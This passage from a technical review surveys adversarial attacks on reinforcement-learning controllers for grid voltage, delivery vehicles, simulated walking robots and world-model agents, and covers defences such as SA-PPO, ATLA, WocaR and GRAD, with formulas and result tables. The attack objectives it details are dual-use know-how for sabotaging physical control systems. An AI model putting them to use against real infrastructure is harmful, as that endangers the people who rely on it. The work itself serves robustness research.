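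The defence failed on SAC, the controller whose performance on daily peaks fell most under the constrained attack. With the same adversary budget, SAC's learning collapsed. With half that budget, SAC adapted at first but collapsed when the adversary next trained. Broda-Milian stopped after these attempts because there were too many settings to search. The earlier controllers for several buildings also used a form of SAC, so other settings might work.

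### Grid voltage and a delivery vehicle

Choosing actions from a list did not make two other energy controllers hard to attack. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) studied a controller for the IEEE 123-bus network, a standard model of a local electricity grid. Every hour, the controller chooses settings for solar inverters, capacitor banks, voltage regulators and batteries. Some of these settings could take continuous values, but the researchers divided them into levels, with 33 for each battery. The controller is meant to keep the voltage at every point of the grid within 5% of its nominal value while wasting little power.

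The attacker changes the voltage readings by up to 0.1, apparently in units of the nominal voltage. That is twice the permitted deviation, so a normal voltage can appear far outside the limits. The attack's loss favours the action that the network itself rates worst.

Chung and Zhang then trained two more controllers, one on observations altered by FGSM and one on observations altered by PGD. The attacks began after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes, so each controller could first learn the normal task. The table gives the average reward per simulated day, where higher is better, followed by the number of voltage violations over 50 test days.

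| Training | No attack | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 / 650 | −23.34 / 3,000 | −19.96 / 5,437 |
| With FGSM | −6.88 / not reported | −9.43 / 0 | −10.35 / 257 |
| With PGD | −6.73 / not reported | −9.16 / 0 | −8.49 / 0 |

The list of settings didn't protect the ordinary controller. FGSM lowered its reward more than PGD did, but PGD caused nearly twice as many violations, so anyone judging by reward alone would have misidentified which attack was more dangerous to the grid.

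Training with PGD removed the violations under both attacks and slightly improved the reward without an attack, whereas alternating training had made the battery controller worse in normal use. Part of the improvement may come from a weak starting point, because the ordinary controller had 650 violations even without an attack and learned more slowly than the other two. Chung and Zhang suggest that the altered observations also helped the controllers explore, which would make them better at the task in general. They tested only the kinds of attack used in training, with the same budget, so an attacker who adapts to the new controller might still cause violations.

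The delivery vehicle in the 2020 study runs on a battery, with a small engine to recharge it on long trips. Its controller adjusts the expected length of the trip, choosing among two increases, two decreases and no change. A longer expected trip makes the engine run sooner. On a 40-mile trip that needed no fuel, an attack with ε = 0.05 made the vehicle burn 2.65 litres. This attack fixed the combined size of the errors added to the seven readings instead of limiting each error, so a single reading could move by as much as 0.13. On a 50-mile trip, FGSM changed each input by at most 0.02 and made the controller shorten the expected trip when it should have lengthened it. This saves fuel but risks emptying the battery before the last delivery.

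That second error is a reversal, although the loss was designed only to produce a different choice. When the correct option is at the end of an ordered list of five, every wrong choice is a step in the same direction, and two of the four are reversals. A battery with 20 levels has many more harmless options close to the correct one. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* recommends adversarial training and input monitoring but tests neither, so there are no post-defence results to compare with those for the grid.

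Strong attacks on continuous controllers of grid voltage seem to be rare in the literature, and attacks on learned controllers of grid frequency seem even rarer. Chung and Zhang note that most studies of learned voltage control test robustness with random errors. Some studies train continuous controllers for worse conditions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (2024) treats uncertainty about how much power homes and solar panels will draw or supply as an attack on the controller's observations. It sets the size of the errors with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past forecast errors to calculate a range likely to contain the true value. The size therefore reflects real uncertainty instead of a round number such as 0.1, but these errors differ from those of an attacker who picks the worst reading at every sensor.

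An attacker who controls devices on the grid may be able to disrupt its voltage without falsifying any readings. In *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (2022), a SAC attacker learned to switch its own equipment rapidly between settings. The grid's voltage control, a fixed rule with no neural network, responded to each switch and began to oscillate, and the voltage left its permitted range.

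## Attacks on simulated walking robots

A battery controller outputs one number, so an attacker can aim to reverse its sign. A controller for a walking robot outputs a vector of torques, one for each joint, and no single change to these torques is the opposite of walking. Reversing the torque at one knee may trip the robot or may make no difference. Researchers have therefore given the attacker several different objectives, which they now commonly compare on simulated walking robots.

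These walkers run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a single leg that hops, Walker2d is a pair of legs that moves in a vertical plane, Ant has four legs, and Humanoid is roughly human-shaped. The controller receives joint angles, speeds and similar measurements, with 17 numbers for Walker2d, 111 for Ant and 376 for Humanoid. In the standard tasks, the reward at each step is roughly the forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the robot falls, so a robot that falls loses all the reward it would still have earned.

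*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* sets the perturbation budget ε at 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid, and 0.2 for Ant. These limits apply after each measurement has been rescaled, usually by dividing it by its standard deviation. With that rescaling, an attack with an ε of 0.05 can change each measurement by up to a twentieth of its standard deviation.

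### Changing the action as much as possible

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, from the same paper, looks for the false observation ŝ that changes the controller's output most. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

choose ŝ within the budget to maximise KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ))

Here π(·|s) is the distribution of actions for the true observation s. The PPO controllers in the study use a Gaussian distribution whose spread does not depend on the observation. For these, the divergence is simply

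½ · Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

where μᵢ is the mean torque for joint i and σᵢ is its spread. A given shift counts for more at a joint where training left little randomness. The shifts are squared, so the attack doesn't care which way a torque moves. As with the squared error, the derivative is zero at the true observation, and the researchers add random noise to the gradient steps to get the search started.

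Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, object to a different habit. Many attacks draw one action at random from the controller's distribution and try to push it away from another random draw. Early in the search, the difference between the two draws is mostly chance, so successive steps can push in opposite directions. Their attack, DAPGD, compares the whole distributions instead, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

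−ln ∫ √(π(a|s) · π(a|ŝ)) da

The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap. It equals 1 if they are identical, which makes the distance zero, and it shrinks as they separate.

For two Gaussians with the same spread, the Bhattacharyya distance is ⅛ · Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ², a quarter of the KL divergence. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so maximizing either one then produces the same steps. The Bhattacharyya distance can have an advantage over MAD only if the false observation also changes the spread.

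Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on a simulated car with two outputs, speed and steering. They report that it lowered the reward by 18.67% more than the best competing attack, averaged over three navigation tasks. Most of that average comes from the task in which the car has to reach the right button, where the advantage was about 45%, compared with 5 to 7% in the other two.

### Lowering the estimated value

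An attacker who wants to do harm can instead use a critic to find out which actions are bad. Write Q(s, a) for the reward that a critic expects if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its controller as usual. The critic-based attack is

choose ŝ within the budget to minimise Q(s, π(ŝ))

The true state s stays in the first position because the false reading changes only the action. An earlier version of the attack put the false observation in both positions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* reports that the corrected version works better.

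PPO's critic estimates only V(s), the value of being in a state, and can't rate individual actions. Attackers have therefore searched for a false sensor reading ŝ that minimises V(ŝ), which is a poor substitute for rating the actions themselves. The search finds a reading that looks bad, perhaps one in which the robot seems to be toppling, but the controller's response to that reading may be harmless.

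The Robust Sarsa attack avoids this problem by training its own critic. The attacker records the controller at work, including the rewards, and fits Q by minimising

Σ [r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first sum trains each estimate to match the reward r at that step plus γ times the estimate for the next state and action, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalises large differences between the estimates for a and for nearby actions â, because a false drop in value would send the attack in a useless direction. The attacker still needs the controller's parameters to compute the perturbations, but not the critic used to train the controller.

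The same paper compares these attacks on PPO controllers. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes, so a lower return means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random errors | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic from training | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
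| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 734 | 927 | 884 |

On Walker2d, MAD reduced the return about as much as random errors did, while Robust Sarsa reduced it by 80% with the same budget. Testing only with MAD would therefore have made this controller seem robust. On Humanoid, MAD was nearly as strong as Robust Sarsa. The attack that used the training critic had no measurable effect on either robot. Humanoid's higher returns under the two weakest attacks are probably due to chance, since its unattacked return had a standard deviation of over 1,000. Each column describes a single trained controller, and PPO controllers vary considerably between training runs, so the attacks could rank differently on another Walker2d controller.

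A larger change to the robot's action can do less harm than a smaller one. Suppose, as an invented example, that Walker2d is standing on one foot, and the attacker can shift either the torque at the raised ankle by 0.6 or the torque at the standing ankle by 0.3. If both joints have the same spread, MAD selects the raised ankle because the squared shift is larger (0.36 compared with 0.09). If each 0.1 of error reduces future reward by 1 unit at the raised ankle and 20 units at the standing one, MAD's choice reduces reward by 6 units, while the other would have reduced it by 60. MAD might also push the standing ankle in the direction that helps the robot balance. The researchers prove that small changes in the action distribution do limited harm, but this doesn't imply that large changes do much harm.

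### Steering the robot towards a chosen state

A third kind of attacker predicts where the robot will end up. Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, introduced a two-step attack based on a learned model of the robot's dynamics. First, the attacker trains a network f to predict the next state from the current state and action. Then the attacker searches for errors that lead to a bad predicted state. In its simplest form, such an attack is

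predicted next state = f(sₜ, π(sₜ + δₜ))

choose δₜ within the budget to minimise the distance from the predicted state to a target state

The target could be a robot with its torso near the ground. The attacker plans several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into f.

Weng and colleagues tested their attack on four MuJoCo bodies, including a walker and a humanoid. They report that it did much better than attacks without a dynamics model, both at lowering performance and at driving the robots into unsafe states. The main attraction of this approach is that the attacker can aim for a particular accident instead of a low score, and doesn't need to know the reward. But someone has to choose the target state, and prediction errors grow as the attacker predicts further ahead.

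The dynamics model may not need to be very accurate. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) applies the same idea to teams of controllers, including several that jointly control one Ant. The researchers trained one dynamics model with a single pass over 200,000 recorded steps, and another with 100 passes over a million steps. Attacks using the two models did similar harm. This is plausible for short predictions, since the attacker mainly needs to know which way to push. The researchers collected the recordings with random actions so that the model would learn the body's physics and not just the habits of one controller.

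### Planning over the whole episode

None of these objectives is quite what the attacker wants, which is to minimise the total reward. For a fixed controller, the attacker looks for a rule ν that turns each true observation into a false one:

choose ν to minimise the expected value of Σ γᵗ · rₜ, where aₜ comes from π(·|ν(sₜ))

For the attacker, the controller is part of the environment. The attacker observes the state, chooses the errors and receives the negative of the robot's reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train it, as in the 2021 paper on learned optimal adversaries.

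The best possible adversary satisfies

W(s) = min over ŝ of the expected value of [r + γ · W(s′)]

where W(s) is the return the robot can still expect from state s if the attack continues. The critic-based attacks use Q instead, which assumes that the controller will see true readings from the next step on. The two can disagree about which error is best.

Suppose one false reading would slow the robot and reduce its reward by 3 units, while another would tilt the torso slightly with no immediate loss of reward. The controller would straighten up if the readings at the next step were true, but another false reading would make the robot fall and lose 500 units. A critic trained on normal episodes rates the tilt as harmless because the controller always recovered in those episodes, so the critic-based attack chooses the reading that slows the robot. An adversary trained over whole episodes can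 learn to cause the tilt and then the fall. In practice it may not, because it learns by trial and error and, for Humanoid, must choose 376 errors at every step.

He, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to make this learning easier in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. Their attack, AAT, learns from recorded episodes that already contain random or gradient-based perturbations. It estimates each perturbation's "advantage", or how much more effective it is than usual for that state, and gives more weight to those with a high advantage. AAT can therefore learn from the most harmful moments of several mediocre attacks. Its network also takes short, medium and long stretches of the recent past as input, so that each perturbation can build on earlier ones.

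In tests that included games and simulated robots, AAT lowered rewards by about 3% more than an existing attack that also plans for future rewards. The small gain from adding memory is not surprising for controllers that react only to their latest observation, if that observation describes the robot's whole physical state, because the best adversary then needs only the current state too. The past matters more when the controller has its own memory or receives only a camera image.

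### Attacking within the time limit

An attacker must compute perturbations for a physical walking robot while it moves, because the robot can't be paused like a simulator. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* finds that an attacker has 0.0079 seconds on Walker2d, which is the time between observations minus the controller's response time.

One FGSM step took about 0.0003 seconds, well within the limit. At that rate, roughly 25 gradient steps would fit, so a moderate PGD attack might also be fast enough on the same computer. The OSFW attack took 0.02 seconds, about two and a half times the limit. It collects observations at the start of the episode, averages their gradients and applies a single perturbation for the rest of the episode, so the robot would have to stop or carry on unattacked while the attacker finished the calculation.

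The fastest attack uses a universal perturbation, a fixed set of errors that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every observation, as if each sensor were slightly miscalibrated. To find these errors, the researchers started with a recorded episode. Wherever the current errors failed to lower the critic's estimate of V by a set amount, the researchers added the smallest further change that would do so, then cut the total back to the budget. They aimed to repeat this until the errors worked on 95% of the observations. The preparation took about 9 seconds for Walker2d and 36 for Humanoid. Adding the errors during the episode took only 0.00003 seconds per step.

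The universal perturbation did more harm than FGSM on Walker2d once ε reached 0.12, although FGSM did more harm on Humanoid. But the attacks in this comparison needed an ε of about 0.2 to work well. The researchers attacked published controllers from the earlier MAD and Robust Sarsa study, where Robust Sarsa needed an ε of only 0.05 to remove most of Walker2d's return. They attribute their attacks' weakness to the objective, since lowering V does not always make the controller choose a bad action, and suggest maximising the change in the action distribution instead. MAD's result on Walker2d suggests that this is unlikely to work well on that robot. Building the universal perturbation with a Robust Sarsa critic might work better.

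### Controllers with a memory

The PPO walkers react only to the latest observation. Many newer controllers contain a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment will change. Controllers in the Dreamer family use each camera image to update an internal summary of what has happened so far, called the latent state, and choose an action from it. One false image can therefore affect several later actions, but later true images can also correct the summary.

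*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks a DreamerV3 controller on a walking task from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. The attacker can change each pixel's colour values by up to 24 on the 0-to-255 scale. The method first runs critic-guided PGD on 600 frames and extracts the 32 pixel patterns that best describe the resulting perturbations. During the attack, it searches only among mixtures of these patterns and blends each new mixture with the previous one.

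The table shows five of the six attacks compared, with the average KL divergence between the normal and attacked actions. Yanchao Sun, Ruijie Zheng and colleagues published PA-AD in 2022. It is a policy-directed attack, meaning it plans in terms of the controller's actions.

| Attack | Change in action (KL) | Loss of reward |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.753 | 1.8% |
| DAPGD | 0.775 | 18.8% |
| Universal perturbation | 1.000 | 23.3% |
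| CIVA | 1.130 | 26.1% |
| PA-AD | 1.350 | 17.4% |

PA-AD changed the actions most but reduced reward less than three of the other attacks. MAD and DAPGD changed the actions by about the same amount, yet DAPGD reduced the robot's reward by ten times as much. MAD's result is suspicious because the attack is meant to maximise the change in actions, shown in the middle column, but it produced the smallest change. Its search probably stopped far short of the best perturbation. Each attack ran for only five episodes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

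The universal perturbation came second although it needs almost no computation during the episode. Constant errors may be more damaging to this kind of controller because they keep pushing the latent state the same way, while errors that vary from frame to frame partly cancel. CIVA's results fit this explanation. Critic-guided PGD over all the pixels reduced the robot's reward by only 12.6%, and a version of CIVA with 32 random patterns reduced it by 6.9%. CIVA was very slightly stronger without blending each mixture with the last (26.8%), but blending made the changes between frames much less noticeable. Wang and colleagues claim that CIVA is about ten times faster than PGD over all the pixels, which is hard to explain because each CIVA step still computes a gradient for every pixel.

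*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader benchmark, which covers four Dreamer-type controllers and 20 tasks, ten with a robot arm and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite, including standing, walking and running. Of its five attacks, one maximises the KL divergence of the action, one minimises V, and one makes the controller's choice of action as random as possible. The other two target the world model, one by moving the latent state as far as possible from its normal value and the other by maximising the difference between the latent state the model predicted and the one it infers from the new image.

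Minimising V did the most harm in 32 of the 80 combinations of controller and task, increasing randomness in 28, changing the action in 12, and each of the attacks on the world model in 4. These counts make the differences look larger than they were. For the most robust controller, R2-Dreamer, the average score on the control suite (where 1 is perfect) was 0.350 when the attack minimised V, 0.351 when it changed the action, and 0.819 with random errors of the same size.

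Minimising V works here, although it did little to the PPO walkers. This may be because Dreamer's actor and critic take the same latent state as input, so errors that distort one network's output tend to distort the other's. That seems likelier than Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that errors in the critic make the controller undervalue good actions, since a trained Dreamer controller picks its actions without using the critic.

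The benchmark also varies the timing of the attack on four control suite tasks. The table gives R2-Dreamer's score when the attack minimises V.

| Frames attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.442 |
| First half of the episode | 0.678 |
| Second half | 0.737 |
| Every second frame | 0.678 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.890 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.940 |

Early attacks did more harm than late ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early errors stay in the latent state after the attack stops. The robot's body could explain the difference equally well, because a walker that has fallen needs time to get up even if its controller has no memory. The lasting effect also looks small. If the harm had stopped as soon as the attack did, the score would have been roughly 0.7, about halfway between the scores under full attack and no attack. The actual score was only slightly lower. Attacking every fourth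 frame did less than a quarter of the harm of attacking every frame, so three unaltered images in a row seem to be enough for the controller to recover most of its performance.

The researchers chose the settings for all five attacks by hand. *WMAttack* (2026) automates the choice of method, number of steps and timing. According to Zhang and colleagues, this kind of search can find stronger attacks than manual selection, so the benchmark's scores may overstate these controllers' robustness.

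Some controllers use their world model while running, trying out actions in it before choosing one. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes two ways to exploit this. The attacker can alter the image so that the model gives it the same latent state as some other scene, and the controller then makes a sensible plan for the wrong situation. The attacker can also make the model misjudge what actions do, so that it predicts for action a the result that would really follow from a different action f(a):

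Q′(s, a) = Q(s, f(a))

If f reverses every torque, the controller will choose the exact opposite of the action it should take, because that opposite action scores highest under its model. An attacker could in principle reverse a whole vector of torques at once in a controller that plans this way.

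## Training simulated walking robots to withstand attacks

The Robust Sarsa attack cut Walker2d's return by 80% while changing each measurement by no more than a twentieth of its standard deviation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, the 2020 paper that introduced the attack, also examines how well any controller can do when its observations may be false. Its theoretical results are discouraging, but they led to a defence that has worked fairly well on simulated walking robots.

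### When no controller is best

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The 2020 paper adds an attacker to form a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). In each state s, the attacker may show the controller a false observation from a set B(s).

A fixed controller has a well-defined worst case. If there are only a few states, one can compute it by starting from any guess at the states' values under attack and repeatedly recomputing each value from the others. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. Finding a controller with a good worst case is much harder, as a small example from the paper shows.

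There are three states, and the attacker may show the controller any state in place of the true one. At each step the controller either stays or moves on, from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 to 1. It earns a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's list of transitions contradicts its rewards, but the values it reports fit this version.) With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a controller that earns 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The table gives the value starting from each state.

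| Controller | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move on in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The first controller performs best in normal operation. Under attack, it earns no reward because the attacker shows it state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 otherwise, which makes every action wrong. The coin-tossing controller ignores its observations, so changing them has no effect on it. The battery controller that learned to rely on the clock was a less extreme example of this.

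The example also has no controller that is best from every starting state. Always staying earns 100 from states 2 and 3, and to match that, a controller must stay whenever it reads "2" or "3". It must also stay whenever it reads "1", because otherwise the attacker could show "1" in states 2 and 3 and lower its reward from them. But a controller that always stays earns 0 from state 1, where the coin-tosser earns 50.

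This is less of a problem in practice because an engineer usually knows roughly how episodes start, and for a fixed mix of starting states this small problem does have a best controller. If all three starting states are equally likely, the controller that always stays averages 66.7 and the one that tosses a coin averages 50. The result also applies only to controllers that react to just the latest observation. The paper suggests that controllers with memory might do better, and several later defences use them.

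### Penalising changes in the action

Although a best controller may not exist, the researchers could limit how much an attack costs any given one. They proved that

largest loss of value ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

where R is the size of the largest possible reward. D is the largest total variation distance between the controller's action distribution for a true observation and its distribution for a permitted false one. This distance is the biggest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

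With γ = 0.99, the constant in front of R · D is about 19,800. Values lie between −100R and 100R, so no attack can reduce the value by more than 200R. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below 200/19,800, or about 1%. For a single Gaussian action with a fixed standard deviation, this means a false reading must shift the mean by no more than about 2.5% of the standard deviation. No useful walking controller is likely to keep the shift that small at the attack budgets in these tests.

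The three-state example shows how loose the bound can be. A controller that picks the right action with probability 0.5 + δ in each state has a value of 50 + 100δ without an attack and 50 − 100δ under the worst one, so the attack lowers its value by 200δ. The distance D is 2δ, so the true loss is 100 · D, while the bound allows a loss of about 19,800 · D.

The bound can't tell an engineer how much reward a controller will keep, then, but it does show that a controller whose actions barely respond to false readings can't lose much. This gives a reason to penalise the response during training. The total variation distance is awkward to compute, so the researchers replaced it with the KL divergence, which limits it from above. They also replaced the maximum over all states with a sum over the states that the robot visits. For a PPO controller with mean torques μᵢ and fixed spreads σᵢ, training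 then adds the penalty

κ · ½ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

The weight κ sets the importance of steadiness relative to reward. The sum contains the quantity that the MAD attack maximises, so this defence, SA-PPO, amounts to training against MAD at every state without feeding the false readings to the simulated robot.

One way to find the maximum over ŝ is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the noisy gradient search that the MAD attack uses, here run for ten steps. It finds a bad reading but perhaps not the worst one, so the penalty may be too small.

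The other way is to calculate an upper limit. The simplest version gives each input an interval instead of a number and works out the interval of every unit in the network, layer by layer. The intervals are valid but often too wide. For example, if two hidden units both equal x and the output is their difference, the output is always zero. But if x is between −0.05 and 0.05, interval arithmetic gives −0.1 to 0.1 because it doesn't account for the two units always being equal. Convex relaxation preserves some of the relationships between units by enclosing each nonlinear unit between simpler functions. The researchers combined the two methods, and the combination takes a few times as long as running the network normally. On walking robots, neither method slows training nearly that much, because the physics simulation takes most of the time.

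The table gives the average return without an attack, then under the strongest of five attacks, for one controller of each kind.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO with attacks on half the steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| SA-PPO (SGLD) | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO (convex relaxation) | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

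With the SGLD penalty, Humanoid kept 92% of its return under attack, Walker2d 50% and Hopper 40%. The researchers trained the ordinary and penalised versions at least 15 times each and found a consistent advantage, so a lucky run doesn't explain the improvement. Training with the calculated upper limit made all three robots slightly less robust than training with the SGLD search, even though only the upper limit guarantees that the penalty covers the worst reading. Perhaps the wide intervals made training suppress responses that no attacker could trigger.

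Robustness did not reduce normal performance much on these tasks, and for Humanoid the penalised controllers did better even without an attack. Humanoid is hard to train, and a controller that reacts sharply to tiny differences in its 376 measurements is probably reacting to differences that don't matter. A moderate penalty removes some of these reactions. Too large a penalty would also suppress reactions the robot needs, such as a quick step after a stumble.

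The results are similar but less consistent for DDPG, which trains controllers that always choose the same action in a given state. For these controllers, the penalty applies to the distance between the actions π(s) and π(ŝ). For the median of 11 trained controllers, the SGLD version raised Ant's return under the strongest attack from 142 to 2,007 and its normal return from 1,487 to 2,186. Hopper's return under attack rose from 606 to 1,609, but its normal return fell by 7%.

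### Why attacked training data often failed

When the researchers simply attacked the robot during half of its training steps, it never learned to walk properly (second row of the table). When they attacked it on every step, Hopper's normal return fell to 6.

The same idea works for image classifiers because a slightly altered picture of a cat still has the label "cat", so the network has a correct answer to learn from. A walking robot has no labels and must discover good actions by trying them. If attacks make it fall within a second, it experiences only falling and never reaches the states in which it could practise walking. The attack is also weak early in training, since it relies on a critic that has barely begun to learn. In this case the attack minimised V(ŝ), which did little harm to a trained Walker2d, so even a controller that had learned to resist it might have failed against Robust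 Sarsa.

Adversarial training did work for the grid voltage controller that Chung and Zhang studied, perhaps because their attacks began only after 1,000 ordinary episodes and an hour of bad voltage did not end the day's episode early. SA-PPO also raises ε gradually, from zero to its full value over the first three quarters of training.

### Training against an adversary that plans ahead

The penalty does not distinguish changes in the action that would make the robot fall from changes that would hardly matter. Alternating training (ATLA), from the 2021 paper on learned optimal adversaries, uses the reward to make this distinction. It trains the controller and a learned adversary in turns, each against a fixed version of the other, so the controller trains against the false readings that most reduce its reward over a whole episode.

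During the controller's turn, training it is an ordinary learning problem, except that several true states can produce the same false reading. Recent observations help distinguish these states, so the ATLA controllers in later comparisons use a small recurrent network with 64 memory units.

The adversary's task is harder than the controller's because it must choose an error for every measurement. The PA-AD attack simplifies this task by having the adversary learn only the direction in which to push the torques, while a separate calculation finds false readings that push them that way. Training the controller and this adversary in alternation is called PA-ATLA.

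Worst-case-aware training (WocaR), which Yongyuan Liang and colleagues also published in 2022, needs no adversary. It uses bounds on the network to find which actions an attacker could cause in each state, then trains a second critic on the assumption that the attacker always causes the worst of them:

Q′(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ · min over â in A(s′) of Q′(s′, â)]

Here A(s′) is the set of actions that false readings could make the controller take in the next state s′. The controller then learns to score well with both this pessimistic critic and the ordinary one. This avoids the extra simulation needed to train an adversary, but it can make the controller too cautious, because loose bounds include actions that no permitted reading would cause.

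### Perturbations that change slowly

All of these methods let the attacker reverse every error from one step to the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, argue that real disturbances are steadier, as when wind keeps blowing from about the same side. They add a second limit:

‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

In most tests ε̄ was a fifth of ε, so an error would need ten steps to swing from one extreme to the other. An attacker on a real system might choose to stay within such a limit, since sudden jumps in the readings revealed the attack on the battery.

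The second limit only removes options from the attacker, so the best attack that obeys it can't be stronger than the best attack without it. But the slow attacks in the experiments did more harm to WocaR controllers than the unrestricted ones, and the harm fell as the researchers loosened the limit. They think the adversary learned faster because it had fewer choices. If so, the unrestricted adversaries were well short of the worst case, and earlier tests against them overstated how robust the controllers were. The slow attacks tended to make a WocaR robot topple to one side, presumably because a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than alternating pushes.

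The GRAD defence also addresses a weakness of training the controller and the adversary in turns. Suppose controller A scores 3,000 against adversary 1 and 1,000 against adversary 2, while controller B's scores are the other way round. Alternating training might produce A, then adversary 2, then B, then adversary 1, then A again, and whichever controller it ends with scores only 1,000 against one of the adversaries. Choosing A or B with equal probability at the start of each episode guarantees an average of 2,000 against either adversary.

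GRAD looks for such mixtures by keeping every controller and adversary trained so far and testing each controller against each adversary. It uses the results to calculate a Nash equilibrium, which is a mix of controllers and a mix of adversaries from which neither side could gain by switching. It then trains a new controller against adversaries drawn from their mix and a new adversary against controllers drawn from theirs, adds both to the collection and repeats.

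Liang and colleagues prove that this process ends close to an equilibrium of the whole game if episodes have limited length, the set of actions is finite, and each new controller and adversary is nearly the best possible. In the worst case, the process could need to train every possible deterministic controller before it gets there. The proof doesn't cover the walking robots in their experiments, because the robots' torques are continuous.

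In those experiments, the researchers trained a new adversary against each trained controller and reported the median of ten training runs. GRAD's returns under slow attacks were on average 45% higher than those of the best competing defence. The competitors included a version of PA-ATLA trained on slow attacks, so training on such attacks doesn't explain the whole difference. The table gives returns for a variant in which the second limit applies to the average error over the past ten steps.

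| Task | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

Here GRAD's lead over the better of the other two ranges from 5% on HalfCheetah (a two-legged body that runs in a vertical plane) to 36% on Humanoid. In a separate test without an attack, GRAD scored 3,482 on Hopper, 4,359 on Walker2d and 6,047 on HalfCheetah, so the attack seems to have lowered its scores on these bodies by 18% to 28%. The researchers found its performance without an attack comparable to that of the other defences.

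GRAD's lead may come partly from more training. It was trained for 10 million steps on the three easier robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA controllers were trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the task. Training GRAD took about 20 hours on one data-centre GPU for the easier robots and 40 for the others.

GRAD withstood changes to the robot's body less well than it withstood false readings. When the researchers changed the range of one of HalfCheetah's actuators, GRAD's return fell from 6,047 to 1,369. Two versions of a method designed for altered physics did worse, scoring 768 and 1,143.

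### Adjusting the strength of the attack

GRAD and ATLA, like simple adversarial training, need a budget fixed in advance, which was a serious difficulty with the battery controller. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) argues that no single budget can be right because some moments are more dangerous than others. A robot in an open field can recover from badly wrong readings, but if its only route crosses a narrow bridge, the same errors may make the task impossible, and the robot would learn nothing from repeated falls.

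The paper therefore limits the damage that an attack may do instead of fixing the size of the errors. An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving if a controller adapted to it could still reach

Q under ξ ≥ Q under the worst attack + α · (Q without attack − Q under the worst attack)

If a robot could earn 100 from some state without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 allows only attacks under which an adapted controller can still earn at least 68. At α = 1 the attack may not reduce what an adapted controller can earn, and at α = 0 any attack within the overall limit is allowed.

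These ideal values are unknown for real tasks, so the method estimates them. A critic learns to predict the return for each state and attack strength, using a slightly older copy of the controller as the reference. At each step, the method checks the predicted return at 40 strengths and finds the largest strength that keeps it above the threshold. It then draws the strength of the attack at random, usually below that value but occasionally above it, so that the critic also learns the effects of stronger attacks. An ordinary gradient attack determines the direction.

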